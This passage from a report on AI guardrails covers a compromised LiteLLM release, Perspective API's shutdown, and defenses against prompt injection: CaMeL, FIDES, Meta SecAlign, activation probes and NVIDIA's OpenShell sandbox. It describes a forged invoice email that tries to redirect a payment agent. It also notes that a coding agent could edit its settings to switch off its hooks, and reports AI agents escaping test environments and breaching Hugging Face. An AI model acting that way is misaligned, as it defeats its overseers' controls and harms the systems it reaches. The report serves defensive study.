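Developers can avoid this by pinning a package, which means specifying the exact version to install. PyPI estimated that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations weren't pinned. During the attack, the malicious versions were installed about 780 times a minute on average, or 46% of the package's usual rate of about 1,700. LiteLLM's official container image used pinned dependencies and wasn't affected.

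The number of victims is unknown. A commenter in *liteLLM compromised?*, a discussion on the Python forum, pointed out that mirrors download every new package automatically, so reports of malware often exaggerate its reach. Mirrors can explain a few hundred downloads of an obscure package, but they are unlikely to explain most of the 119,000 downloads in two and a half hours. Automated builds probably account for many of them, and these can still do harm because build systems often hold the credentials the malware targeted.

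Malware is especially harmful in a gateway, which typically holds the company's keys for every model provider and handles the text of every request. That same access makes a gateway a convenient place for guardrails. Antivirus drivers in the Windows kernel involve a similar trade-off, since the access that makes them effective also makes their failures worse.

Wide use also helped end the attack. PyPI received 13 reports from users, the first 79 minutes after the upload. A rarely used package with the same malware might have stayed up much longer.

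LiteLLM released a clean version within a week. It had 15 to 20 million downloads a week before the attack, or roughly 65 to 87 million a month, and more than 100 million by May. Installing a corrected version was far easier than moving to a competitor, as it had been with OpenSSL after Heartbleed. The attack exposed a weakness in how LiteLLM published its software, and the developers could fix that without changing the product, so staying was reasonable for most users.

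### The closure of Perspective API

Perspective API is a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, that scores text for toxicity. It began in 2017 and at its peak handled 500 million requests a day, including comments on the New York Times website. It will shut down on December 31, 2026. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw will not directly help users migrate.

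The service is older than today's guardrails and its code was never open, but it has the same basic interface. A program sends a short text and receives a number between 0 and 1. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, call it the de facto standard for measuring toxicity. They found 241 papers that used or studied it and sorted 223 of them by purpose:

- 83 tested it against other classifiers
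- 61 used it to evaluate language models
- 50 used it to study online conversations
- 29 used it to filter the text that language models learn from.

Hartmann and colleagues attribute Perspective's success partly to its price, speed and famous backers, and partly to path dependence. Once well-known benchmarks had adopted it, other researchers used it to make their results comparable. Each new paper made the shared measure more useful to the next researcher, which makes this the clearest case of increasing returns among AI safety tools. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is qualitative.

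Dependence on the service caused problems well before Jigsaw announced the closure. Jigsaw retrained the model without giving users a way to keep the old version. When other researchers rescored a popular set of test prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way. The number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. The rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a major benchmark, although the language models had not changed.

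Some developers used Perspective both to remove toxic text from a model's training data and to grade the finished model. The service tends to score African-American English and harmless mentions of gay people as toxic, so filtering removes too much of that text. Grading the model with the same service can't reveal the mistake. A guardrail classifier could cause a similar problem if a company used it to label the test examples for the classifier that replaces it.

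Researchers may not have had anything better to use. Perspective performed very poorly at detecting hate speech in realistic tests, but it did better than academic models. By Liebowitz and Margolis's standard, keeping the best available tool isn't harmful lock-in. The stronger complaint is that researchers built a decade of work on a service they couldn't inspect, copy or keep at a fixed version.

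Perspective's closure forces every remaining user to switch, and some replacements keep much of the old design. Discourse, which makes forum software, has told users of its Perspective plugin to migrate. Vettly's *Perspective API shutting down in 2026* advertises a "drop-in replacement" that maps Perspective's categories to its own. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data Jigsaw released, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen.

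Perspective scores each text without information about who wrote it, whom it addresses or what came before, which is one reason it can misclassify a reply to abuse as abuse. A replacement that accepts only the same short text will have the same limitation, however good its model is. Some successors accept more information. Llama Guard, for example, can take the conversation and a written policy as input.

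Open-source guardrails carry less of this risk. LLM Guard's users can still run the archived code to reproduce an old result, while Perspective's users will have only the scores they saved. Hartmann and colleagues have published scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, and have asked Jigsaw to release its models and labeling guidelines before they become inaccessible. Meta transferred its benchmarking platform, Dynabench, to the industry consortium MLCommons in 2022 instead of closing it.

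## Which stronger AI defenses have reached deployment, and how

Anthropic and Google now use activation probes to screen requests to their own models. Several large developers also train their models to ignore instructions that arrive inside emails and web pages. Microsoft has released information-flow control as an experimental option for people who build agents.

Of the three approaches, information-flow control seems to be the furthest from routine use. Yet a company that rents a model through an interface can usually adopt it, because the company can track data through its own agent even when it can't read the model's activations or change its training. This suggests that lack of access to the model isn't the main obstacle to stronger defenses.

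### CaMeL and the AgentDojo benchmark

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025. It develops an idea of Simon Willison's, which is to keep the model that can act apart from the model that reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, explains its parts. In the invoice assistant they would work like this:

1. A planning model reads the bookkeeper's request, but no emails, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program searches the mail, extracts an amount and an account number from each invoice, and pays.
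2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the mail search. It tags each value with its source and with the people who may read it.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads each email and extracts the two values. The interpreter stores them with their tags.
4. Before each payment, a policy receives the tool's name, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

The note in the forged email can't add a step that changes the supplier's bank details, because the program was complete before any model read the email. The email can still supply a false account number, but the number's tag shows where it came from, so the policy can deny the payment.

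*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that none of this requires retraining the model or reading its internals. It also criticizes the choice of Python, whose flexibility makes it hard to prove in advance where information can flow.

Many tests of such systems use *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 security cases. It simulates an office, a travel service, a bank and a Slack workspace. In each security case, an attacker has planted an instruction in data that the agent will read. The benchmark records whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted.

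Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentDyn* that CaMeL brings the attacker's success rate on AgentDojo close to zero and keeps the agent useful, but they argue that the benchmark is too easy on defenses of this kind. In one task, the agent must pay a bill stored in a file, and it can predict both steps, reading the file and sending the money, before it opens anything. Only 6 of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. AgentDojo also contains few helpful instructions from outsiders, such as a checkout page that tells the customer to log in first, so a defense can ignore every outside instruction with almost no loss of usefulness.

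Li and colleagues built a harder benchmark with 60 tasks and 560 attack cases. Every task requires replanning and includes a helpful outside instruction. The average task takes 7.1 steps, compared with about 3.5 in AgentDojo. CaMeL lost much of its usefulness on this benchmark because it depends on a plan made at the start. Two text filters misclassified helpful instructions as attacks so often that the agent completed almost no tasks, while another, Meta's Prompt Guard 2, gave too little protection.

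The new benchmark includes only the kind of task that is hardest for CaMeL, so the results probably overstate the loss in ordinary work. Paying invoices, for example, is closer to AgentDojo's tasks, because the steps rarely change from month to month.

### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025), lets the agent plan as it goes. It gives every piece of data two labels. An integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind.

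The confidentiality label can prevent leaks even when nobody is attacking. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, who asks an agent to answer some emails. Priya has sent Alex the quarterly sales figures, and Marco has written to ask about them. Each email's label lists who may read it, which is {Alex, Priya} for Priya's email and {Alex, Marco} for Marco's. A reply that draws on both has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send it to Marco without approval.

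In the invoice assistant, FIDES would replace the untrusted text of each email with the name of a variable before the planning model sees it. The model then has three ways to use the variable:

- It can pass the variable to a tool without seeing what is inside.
- It can put a question about the variable to a separate model that has no tools. The answer goes into another variable.
- It can open the variable and read the text, but then FIDES treats its later decisions as untrusted.

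A policy checks the labels before each consequential tool call, but it can exempt very short answers. For example, if the separate model can answer only yes or no to "Does this email contain an invoice?", an attacker can influence only one bit of information, which is too little to carry an instruction.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o. On this benchmark, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none succeeded against FIDES with its policies turned on, although the benchmark counted three. The researchers inspected the disputed cases for all the agents they tested and found that some attacks had been blocked, some had produced messages the policy allowed, and others had changed only the wording of a text.

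The policies in that test did not check whether a tool's arguments were trusted. An agent could therefore decide to pay an invoice based on trusted data, but still pass the forged account number to the payment tool inside a variable. The company would need a stricter policy that also checks arguments, which FIDES can enforce.

FIDES made the agent much less useful. With no attack under way, it completed 50% of tasks on average, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. The share fell from 75% to 59% in the office setting, from 70% to 41% in travel, from 99% to 53% in banking and from 93% to 48% in Slack. An ordinary agent under the same policies completed 42%, so hiding text in variables recovered part of the loss.

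Many of the banking tasks failed by design because they required reading a file and following the payment instructions in it, which the policy forbids. Other failures came from GPT-4o confusing variable names or failing to query the separate model when it could have. These errors were less common with o1, a stronger model at the time, which raised the completion rate for travel tasks from 41% to 68%. Both models are now old, and the defense would probably reduce completion less with a current one, though tasks that the policy is meant to block would still fail.

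Several systems from the second half of 2026 try to reduce these losses. *APPA* (2026) searches for another permitted route when a policy blocks a call. *SPA* (2026) extends protection to agents that handle one request after another. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced a tool call and drops the labels of the rest, to limit label creep. On AgentDojo, it kept the labels of almost all the attacks, and a policy like FIDES's then stopped all 34 attack calls. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a version of CaMeL that sends instructions and data between cooperating agents through separate channels.

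*Flowsh* (2026) moves the tracking into the shell, the program through which an agent runs commands. Tasks took 25% to 34% longer and used 24% to 55% more tokens than in a laxer setup. Costa and colleagues did not try to make FIDES efficient and gave no comparable figure.

### Information-flow control in Microsoft's products

On May 20, 2026, a year after the paper, Microsoft released FIDES as part of its Agent Framework, a library for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes it as experimental, and developers must turn it on. FIDES runs as middleware before and after each tool call. The developer labels what each tool returns and specifies which labels each sensitive tool will accept. If a call breaks a rule, the framework blocks it or requires a person's approval.

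By default, the framework treats anything without a label as trusted and public. If a developer forgot to label the company's mail search, the framework would treat the forged email as trusted, just like the company's own records. Microsoft has asked users whether it should reverse this default, which would be safer but would block more legitimate work at first.

GitHub's command-line coding agent, Copilot CLI, has a similar experimental option. So far it enforces rules only for selected tools from GitHub's own Model Context Protocol (MCP) server. That server can attach labels to its results in a metadata field that MCP already had, so programs that don't support the labels can ignore them. Microsoft has published a gateway that adds labels for servers that don't supply them. Someone still has to describe each tool's output, write a function that carries labels from the tool's inputs to its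 results, and choose a policy.

CaMeL itself doesn't seem to have a documented commercial deployment.

### Training a model to ignore instructions in data

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) builds the defense into the model. It adds a new role, called "input", to the chat messages. The application puts the user's request in the usual role and outside text, such as an email, in the "input" role. Training teaches the model to obey the user's request and treat the outside text only as material to work on.

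Each training example starts with an ordinary task, such as writing a recipe for a dish, and an input, such as "omelette". The researchers insert an unrelated instruction into the input, for instance a question about the origins of yoga. They then generate two answers with the model as it was before this training, a recipe and an explanation of yoga. Direct preference optimization trains the model to make the recipe more likely and the explanation less likely.

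In training, an earlier version, SecAlign, always put the inserted instruction at the end. The model learned to ignore whatever came last, which in many agents is the user's own request. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, trained this way, completed only 6% of AgentDojo's tasks. Meta SecAlign puts about half of the inserted instructions at the beginning instead. It also trains on answers in the model's own style rather than answers from an older OpenAI model.

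The new version reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo from 14.7% to 1.9%. Task completion rose from 60% to 85%, but that gain is specific to Llama 3.3, which often failed to produce a usable tool call before the training. Qwen3.6-27B, a newer model, is a better guide to the usual effect on task completion. It completed 87.6% of tasks after the training, down from 89.7%, and successful attacks fell from 26.7% to 2.2%. The trained model costs no more to run than the original.

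Text filters generally do much worse against attackers who adapt to them than against a fixed set of attacks, and Meta SecAlign has the same weakness. In one adaptive test, 47% of attacks on the 70B model succeeded, down from 98% before training. Chen and colleagues conclude that prompt injection remains unsolved, and cite work from 2026 on training against stronger attacks. The defense also doesn't protect against an email that gives a false account number but contains no instruction.

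Meta SecAlign's weights are free to download under licenses that permit commercial use, but Chen and colleagues don't name a product that uses them. Large developers train similar defenses into their own models. Google says it uses adversarial training, in which a model practices on attacks, for Gemini in its Workspace office software. SecurityWeek reports that one adaptive attack in an email test succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. Gavish (2026), a member of Google's security team, wrote in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from.

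Customers get these defenses through the ordinary chat interface. When Chen and colleagues placed AgentDojo's attacks in the tool role of that interface, 0.2% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 and 2.3% against Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Both companies may also run defenses that outsiders can't see, so training may not account for all of this resistance. Still, a company could switch to either model and gain much of this protection without changing the format of its requests.

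### Anthropic's probes

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers deal with a different threat, a user who tries to get dangerous help from the model. The first version read only text. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and refused an extra 0.38% of requests, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

That version checked the request and the reply separately. Attackers learned to make a reply look harmless without the request, for example by having the model refer to chemicals as food flavorings. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026) therefore gave the classifier the request and reply together. They later added a probe to reduce the computation required.

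As the model writes, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds the results to get a score for how harmful the exchange looks so far. The system averages this score over recent tokens so that a single odd word doesn't raise an alarm. If the score passes a threshold, a text classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 also reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. About 5.5% of traffic reaches this second stage.

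To test the system, outside testers looked for a general method of getting answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. They compared four designs:

- Separate checks on request and reply had 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts.
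- One text classifier that saw the whole exchange had 2 in 226,000.
- A small text classifier that passed suspicious exchanges to a larger one had 5 in 569,000.
- The system with the probe had 1 in 198,000.

The probe system has the lowest rate, but one vulnerability is too few to show that it is safer. If its true rate matched that of the two text classifiers, testers would expect about 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts and would find one or none about 48% of the time, assuming the attempts were independent.

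The saving in computing power is much clearer. The probe system needed about an eighth as much as the two text classifiers and 3.5% as much as the separate checks. If those checks still added about 24% to the computing power needed to run the model, the probe system adds less than 1%.

The system refused 0.05% of requests in a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, far below the original 0.38%. The probe alone does not explain the drop, because Cunningham and colleagues also measured 0.073% for their version of the separate checks and 0.036% for the two text classifiers. They say the system guards Sonnet 4.5, but these figures come from a shadow deployment, in which a system normally scores real traffic without blocking it.

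### Google's probes and a successor

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. Their main difficulty was with long prompts. A simple probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so a short harmful request barely changes the average when it is surrounded by hundreds of thousands of harmless words of code. The simple probe missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts. Google's chosen design, which averages the score over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest result, missed 3%.

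The researchers tested the probe on nine sets of prompts, most of which differed deliberately from the training data. It raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and missed between 2% and 42% of attacks, depending on the set. Their combined error score counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The probe scored 2.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text, scored 2.0%, but the probe cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run. Using Flash only for the 8% of prompts on which the probe's output was least certain produced a lower error than either achieved alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

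Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes Google now runs in public versions of Gemini. They give no results from that deployment, and they report that their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

In November 2026, Reflection AI published a probe for its model Beam. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes the probe, which is designed to keep a running summary of the conversation and mark the point where harm begins. The researchers compared it with a text monitor that used the language model Kimi K3, setting both to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless sessions. The probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages and the text monitor 72.7%. The probe had learned from the same kind of labels that the researchers used to score the test, which probably gave it an advantage.

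Alfano and colleagues built the probe into vLLM and SGLang, two programs many companies use to run open models. With 64 users at once, the probe reduced Beam's output by only 0.6%, though it needed an extra graphics processor.

### The results side by side

The percentages below come from tests of different threats, so they can't rank the defenses.

| | CaMeL | FIDES | Meta SecAlign | Constitutional Classifiers++ | Gemini probes |
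|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Prompt injection | Prompt injection and data leaks | Prompt injection | Users seeking help with weapons | Users seeking help with cyberattacks |
| Main test | AgentDojo | AgentDojo | AgentDojo and five other attack tests | 198,000 attempts by human testers | Nine sets of prompts |
| Attacks that got through | Almost none | None, after manual review | 1.9% on AgentDojo (Llama 3.3 70B) | One high-risk vulnerability | 2% to 42%, depending on the set |
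| Effect on ordinary use | Small on AgentDojo, severe on AgentDyn | Tasks completed fell from 84% to 50% with GPT-4o | At most 2.7 points lost on eight tests (Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.05% of requests refused | 0.7% false alarms on ordinary short prompts |
| Added running cost | A second model and an interpreter | Extra model calls | None | 3.5% of the earlier system's | Under 1/10,000 of a text classifier's |
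| Access required | Harness and tools | Harness and tools | Model weights and message roles | Activations | Activations |
| Documented use | No product found | Experimental option in Microsoft's Agent Framework | Free weights, no product found | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Public versions of Gemini |

### How much access explains

Access plainly limits who can build a probe. Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI each trained the model that their probe reads.

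Providers usually don't give customers the activations, partly because there is so much data. Cunningham and colleagues use the example of a model whose 46 layers each produce 4,096 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, a 1,000-token reply would come with about 377 megabytes of activations. Google's probes read a single layer, which would be about 8 megabytes for the same model. Providers may also want to keep their models' workings secret or avoid giving attackers a way to practice.

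But access to activations doesn't explain when the model owners adopted probes. Anthropic could read Claude's activations in early 2025, yet its first system used only text. It moved to probes once they were nearly as accurate as a text classifier and used far less compute. Google had the same access from the start but first had to make probes work on long prompts. Alfano and colleagues write that poor accuracy, difficulty in locating the harm, and the compute needed to run a probe on every token have kept probes from spreading.

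Customers who can't use a probe may not lose much protection, because they can run a text classifier on the same conversations. In Google's tests, a text classifier did slightly better than the chosen probe, and in Anthropic's tests the two were close. Reflection AI's results favor the probe more strongly. Customers have to pay for the classifier, but the extra cost would be small for a company with a few hundred conversations a day.

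The defenses a company deploys also depend on which risks it is responsible for. Anthropic and Google built their probes to stop people from using their models for weapons or cyberattacks, which is a risk to the public and to the developer's reputation. The company with the invoice assistant would have little use for these particular probes, even with full access to the model's activations, because its one bookkeeper isn't going to ask for help with either.

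Information-flow control is the best test of the access explanation, because any company that controls its own agent can use it with a rented model. The loss of a third of all tasks in the FIDES test would be enough to deter most companies, and someone also has to label every tool. The released version is only about six months old and still experimental. Reduced usefulness and immaturity therefore explain its slow progress much better than access to the model does.

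Access to all the components a defense needs still seems to matter. Microsoft controls the Agent Framework, and its subsidiary GitHub controls both Copilot CLI and the MCP server that supplies the labels, so Microsoft could change all the parts that have to work together. Most companies would have to persuade several suppliers to make such changes. But Microsoft's researchers also invented FIDES, just as Anthropic's and Google's researchers developed their companies' probes, so companies may be deploying what their own staff know best.

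Google Cloud has adopted a lighter check that also works without the model's internals. UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise* describes a system that checks each tool call against the user's intent and plain-language rules before the tool runs. The system is unlikely to match the guarantees of FIDES because plain language needs interpretation. But the company could write the rule "never change bank details because of an email" in a minute, much less work than labeling four tools and a database.

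Companies that run open models can read activations and replace weights. If lack of access were the main obstacle to deploying stronger defenses, these companies should be using probes and models like Meta SecAlign far more than companies that rent models. No such difference is documented, but this is only weak evidence that access isn't the main obstacle, because companies rarely publish their defenses and the vLLM and SGLang versions of Reflection AI's probe only appeared in November.

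The early guardrail tools did little to cause these obstacles. Model providers decide whether customers can read activations, and they would face the same decision if NeMo Guardrails and Llama Guard had never existed. Microsoft attached FIDES through middleware around tool calls, the same kind of hook that many text guardrails use. Because developers already knew this interface, the stronger defense was easier to install, though the data still had to be labeled.

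## Agent runtimes and other attempts to change where defenses attach

NVIDIA released one of the first guardrail toolkits in 2023. Three years later, it began promoting OpenShell, an open-source runtime that attaches defenses at a different point by running the whole agent, including its harness, in a sandbox. OpenShell limits the files, servers and credentials that the agent can reach, regardless of what the conversation contains.

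A company can put OpenShell under an agent that already has text guardrails, because the two defenses attach in different places. NVIDIA lists Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI among the coding agents that OpenShell can run.

### How OpenShell enforces a policy

In OpenShell, an administrator writes a policy file that lists what the agent may do, and a component called the supervisor applies it. According to NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works*, the supervisor sets the file rules, removes privileges and then launches the agent as a restricted process. The Linux kernel enforces the file rules, so they also bind any program that the agent writes or starts.

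The agent's network traffic must pass through a proxy, which checks the destination and the program making the request. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, the supervisor can allow a read and block a write through the same interface for some kinds of traffic, including web requests and Model Context Protocol (MCP) calls. The agent holds only placeholder credentials, which the supervisor replaces with the real ones after a request passes the checks. If someone tricked the agent into emailing out the company's bank password, it could send only the placeholder.

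Suppose the company with the invoice assistant runs it in OpenShell. The policy lets the assistant read mail, read supplier records and send payments to the bank. The model reads the forged email and calls the tool that changes the supplier's bank details. The tool sends a write request to the supplier database, and the supervisor blocks it because the policy only lets the assistant read those records. The wording of the email doesn't affect the decision, because the supervisor only compares the request with the policy.

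File and process limits stay fixed for the life of a sandbox, while network rules and credentials can change as the agent runs. A gateway distributes these changes to all of a company's sandboxes. If a supervisor can't fetch an update, it keeps the last configuration that worked. The agent stays within limits, but until the connection returns, it may keep a permission the administrator has just withdrawn.

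In the design NVIDIA documented before version 0.1, the supervisor ran inside the sandbox as a separate process from the agent. NVIDIA now describes its enforcement as entirely outside the agent's workload. The added separation is better because an agent that escapes its restrictions can reach less of the enforcement code.

OpenShell also has a policy prover, which uses formal logic to check whether a policy's permissions stay inside a boundary the operator has defined. If they don't, it identifies a specific action that crosses the boundary. The company could use it to confirm that no combination of rules lets the assistant write to the supplier records. The prover can't determine whether the boundary is the right one.

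### A permitted payment to the wrong account

The forger can still get paid. If the model sends 4,800 euros to the account number on the invoice without checking the supplier records, the supervisor receives a payment request that the policy allows and supplies the bank credential.

OpenShell has a hook that could help. NVIDIA's *Supervisor Middleware* describes how an outside service can examine a web request after the policy has admitted it and before the supervisor adds credentials. The service can allow the request, deny it or replace its contents. A newer edition extends this to responses. The company could write a service that checks the account number in each payment against the company's supplier list and denies the payment if the number isn't there.

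This check would stop the forged payment. It would also stop payments to a supplier that really had changed banks, until the bookkeeper updated the list. But if the bookkeeper believes the email and adds the thief's account, the payment goes through, because the runtime can check the payee against the list but can't verify the list itself.

The supervisor also cannot reliably trace where the number came from. The incoming email and the outgoing payment both pass through the supervisor, but in between the number passes through the model. Because of this same gap, information-flow systems must either allow label creep or hide the text from the planning model.

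Some actions don't cross the sandbox's boundary. If a model provider hosts a tool on its own servers, the tool acts from there, and the company's runtime can inspect only the exchange with the model.

### NVIDIA's case against relying on the harness

NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* accepts that the harness is the natural place to steer an agent, because it manages the agent's loop, context and tools. But developers increasingly want harnesses they can alter. DeepSeek Harness, for example, lets them replace core behaviors with plugins. NVIDIA argues that a layer built to be modified can't reliably enforce rules against its own modification. It adds that safety logic in a harness contains assumptions about model behavior that go out of date as models improve, and that a check isn't an effective control if the agent can decide whether to call it. NVIDIA therefore wants the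 runtime to be in place before the harness starts.

The argument is strongest for agents that can edit the files their harness loads. One line in a settings file turns off most of Claude Code's hooks, and a coding agent that can edit that file could add the line.

NVIDIA's argument is weaker where the developer has locked the harness's code and settings. Administrators can modify a runtime too, so the check only has to be protected from the agent. Ordinary file permissions can stop the agent from changing it. However, something outside the harness has to enforce those permissions, so most of NVIDIA's conclusion still holds.

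The harness also has information that the runtime lacks, such as which user made a request and which email a tool result came from. A rule that depends on this information has to run in the harness or receive the data from it. NVIDIA says that both kinds of control are necessary but that only the infrastructure is "authoritative". It concedes that a policy can be wrong, and that an interface the policy allows can still have harmful effects. For the invoice company, a check in the harness might prevent more fraud than one in the runtime, even though it is less authoritative.

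### Sentry

On September 28, 2026, NVIDIA launched the Open Agent Safety Platform, which combines OpenShell with a new monitor called Sentry. Sentry runs on BlueField-4, a data processing unit (DPU), which is a separate server processor that handles work such as network traffic. In NVIDIA's Vera Rubin systems, the DPU sits on the server's only path to the model, according to NVIDIA (2026).

If an agent escaped from OpenShell and took over the server's main processor, it could switch off any monitor running there. Sentry would still be running on the other chip and could cut the agent off from the model. NVIDIA says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds (Mascellino, 2026, *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents*). Sentry therefore protects against an agent that breaks its limits, but it does little to stop an agent from paying a thief while staying within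 them.

NVIDIA launched its new platform after AI agents had escaped several times during testing. In July, OpenAI's models got out of a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. NVIDIA vice president Justin Boitano told reporters that the platform "could have stopped the breach", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia debuts system designed to stop AI agents from going awry* (2026).

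That is plausible, because OpenShell denies any connection that the policy doesn't list. But the laboratories also meant their environments to be closed, and the models found routes that nobody expected. A published test of whether capable models can break out of OpenShell would be much better evidence. NVIDIA also has a stake in the answer, because it sells the hardware for this solution and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has presented AI safety as an engineering problem that doesn't call for more regulation.

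### Partners and users

NVIDIA's announcements name many well-known companies, but they describe very different levels of involvement.

| Evidence | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| More than 100 organizations, including Anthropic and Microsoft, are "working with" the platform | Interest; the phrase could cover anything from early talks to daily use |
| Canonical and Red Hat are integrating OpenShell, and Microsoft is collaborating on a Windows version | Development work as of June 2026 |
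| Salesforce has connected OpenShell to Slack, so that people can review an agent's activity and approve its requests | A working integration, with no figure for its users |
| Noma Security's monitoring product has worked with OpenShell since October 2026 | Another company has built on the runtime |

NVIDIA (2026) describes the June plans, and Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell* describes the Noma integration. None of this shows how many agents run under OpenShell in production. Boitano would not comment on whether OpenAI or Anthropic planned to use the platform to monitor their training runs. Version 0.1 is recent, so a lack of documented deployments in December 2026 is weak evidence that companies have decided against it.

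### Which parts are open

OpenShell's code is under the Apache license, so anyone can change it and sell the result. It runs on common container systems such as Docker and Kubernetes and doesn't need an NVIDIA chip. Its file and process restrictions rely on standard Linux features.

Unlike OpenShell, Sentry needs NVIDIA's BlueField-4 processor. The Straits Times describes both tools as open source, whereas Mascellino applies the term only to OpenShell. The license matters less than usual here, since a user who copied Sentry's code would still need the processor to run it. NVIDIA builds BlueField-4 into every Vera Rubin compute and storage system, so customers who buy those servers for their speed also get the hardware Sentry needs. This is an effective way to spread a defense, and it gives NVIDIA an advantage over any company whose monitor needs a separate purchase.

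NVIDIA decides how OpenShell's interfaces change, including its policy format and hooks. It introduced a stable release schedule and an upgrade guide with version 0.1. But version 0.1.7, released on November 3, made a small change to the audit log that broke systems able to read only older versions of the log format, and every affected customer had to adapt.

### Whether runtimes refute lock-in

OpenShell is evidence against a strong version of the exclusion claim. Although text guardrails had a three-year head start, the maker of NeMo Guardrails still built OpenShell, which uses a different integration point and can be installed without removing NeMo Guardrails.

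For the same reason, OpenShell is weak evidence about whether people would give up an early tool. A company that adds a runtime keeps its existing guardrails, so it avoids the work of replacing them. The defenses that depend most on other software, such as information-flow control, still depend on it when the agent runs in a sandbox.

Companies could also come to depend on runtimes. A company that uses OpenShell for two years will have policies in its format, middleware services written for its hooks, and other programs that read its logs. Removing OpenShell would leave the agent unchanged, so it would be easier than rewriting an agent for a new framework. But the company would have to translate and retest the policies, and a mistake could expose real credentials.

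OpenShell avoids the problem that Windows had with antivirus products because it already has restricted hooks that let a security company check traffic without putting its own code in the supervisor. NVIDIA's *Gateway Interceptors* describes another hook, which lets an outside service examine policy changes and reject any that would weaken a policy.

Dependence on one company's software is a separate worry. Kerravala (2026), in *Nvidia built the AI factory*, recalls a critical flaw in NVIDIA's container software, disclosed by the security company Wiz in 2025, that let a program escape from its container. Kerravala points out that such a bug puts the whole industry at risk when nearly every AI workload runs on one company's code. If OpenShell became the standard runtime, a bug in its supervisor would have a similar reach. Sentry might contain some of the damage, although it comes from the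 same company.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

NVIDIA and other companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026 to develop and share open security tools. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) lists 37 partners. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* lists more than 120, including Microsoft, LangChain, Red Hat, CrowdStrike and the developers of vLLM, but not OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta.

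The alliance's partners include many of the companies that would have to adopt a shared interface for AI defenses, but its stated work so far is finding and fixing vulnerabilities with open tools. In its announcement, the alliance also urges governments not to impose blanket restrictions on open models. Members have contributed useful components, including SPIFFE/SPIRE, which verifies the identity of the agent or service making a request, and NOOA, an NVIDIA research framework meant to make agents easier to test and audit. Neither provides a common hook for guardrails or a common label for untrusted data.

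The alliance's independence is also unclear. Jim Zemlin, who runs the Linux Foundation, called it "NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance". The foundation often provides a neutral home for projects that competitors share, but it joined the alliance as a partner.

Safetensors, one of the alliance's own examples, suggests a better arrangement. Hugging Face offered this safe file format for model weights to the PyTorch Foundation. NVIDIA agreed in September to buy Hugging Face for about $13 billion, but the sale shouldn't give NVIDIA sole control of the format, because a foundation holds it. NVIDIA could also offer OpenShell's policy format and hooks to a foundation, which would give competing runtimes more reason to support them.

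### A defense built from existing hooks

*OpenClaw PRISM* (Li, 2026) shows how much a developer can add to an agent runtime without permission. PRISM is a security layer for OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents. It uses ten hooks that OpenClaw already offers, so Li didn't have to fork OpenClaw and keep merging new releases into a separate copy.

The hooks cover most of an agent's work. PRISM can scan a message when it arrives, check a tool call before it runs, clean a tool's result before the agent stores it, and search an outgoing message for passwords. It also keeps a risk score that rises with each suspicious event and fades over time. As the score rises, PRISM first warns the model not to obey instructions in outside text, then blocks dangerous tools, and then stops the agent from starting other agents. An attack spread over several harmless-looking messages may therefore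 still trigger a response.

Li compared several versions on 80 test cases, 44 of them attacks.

| Version | Attacks blocked | Harmless cases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0 of 44 | 0 of 36 |
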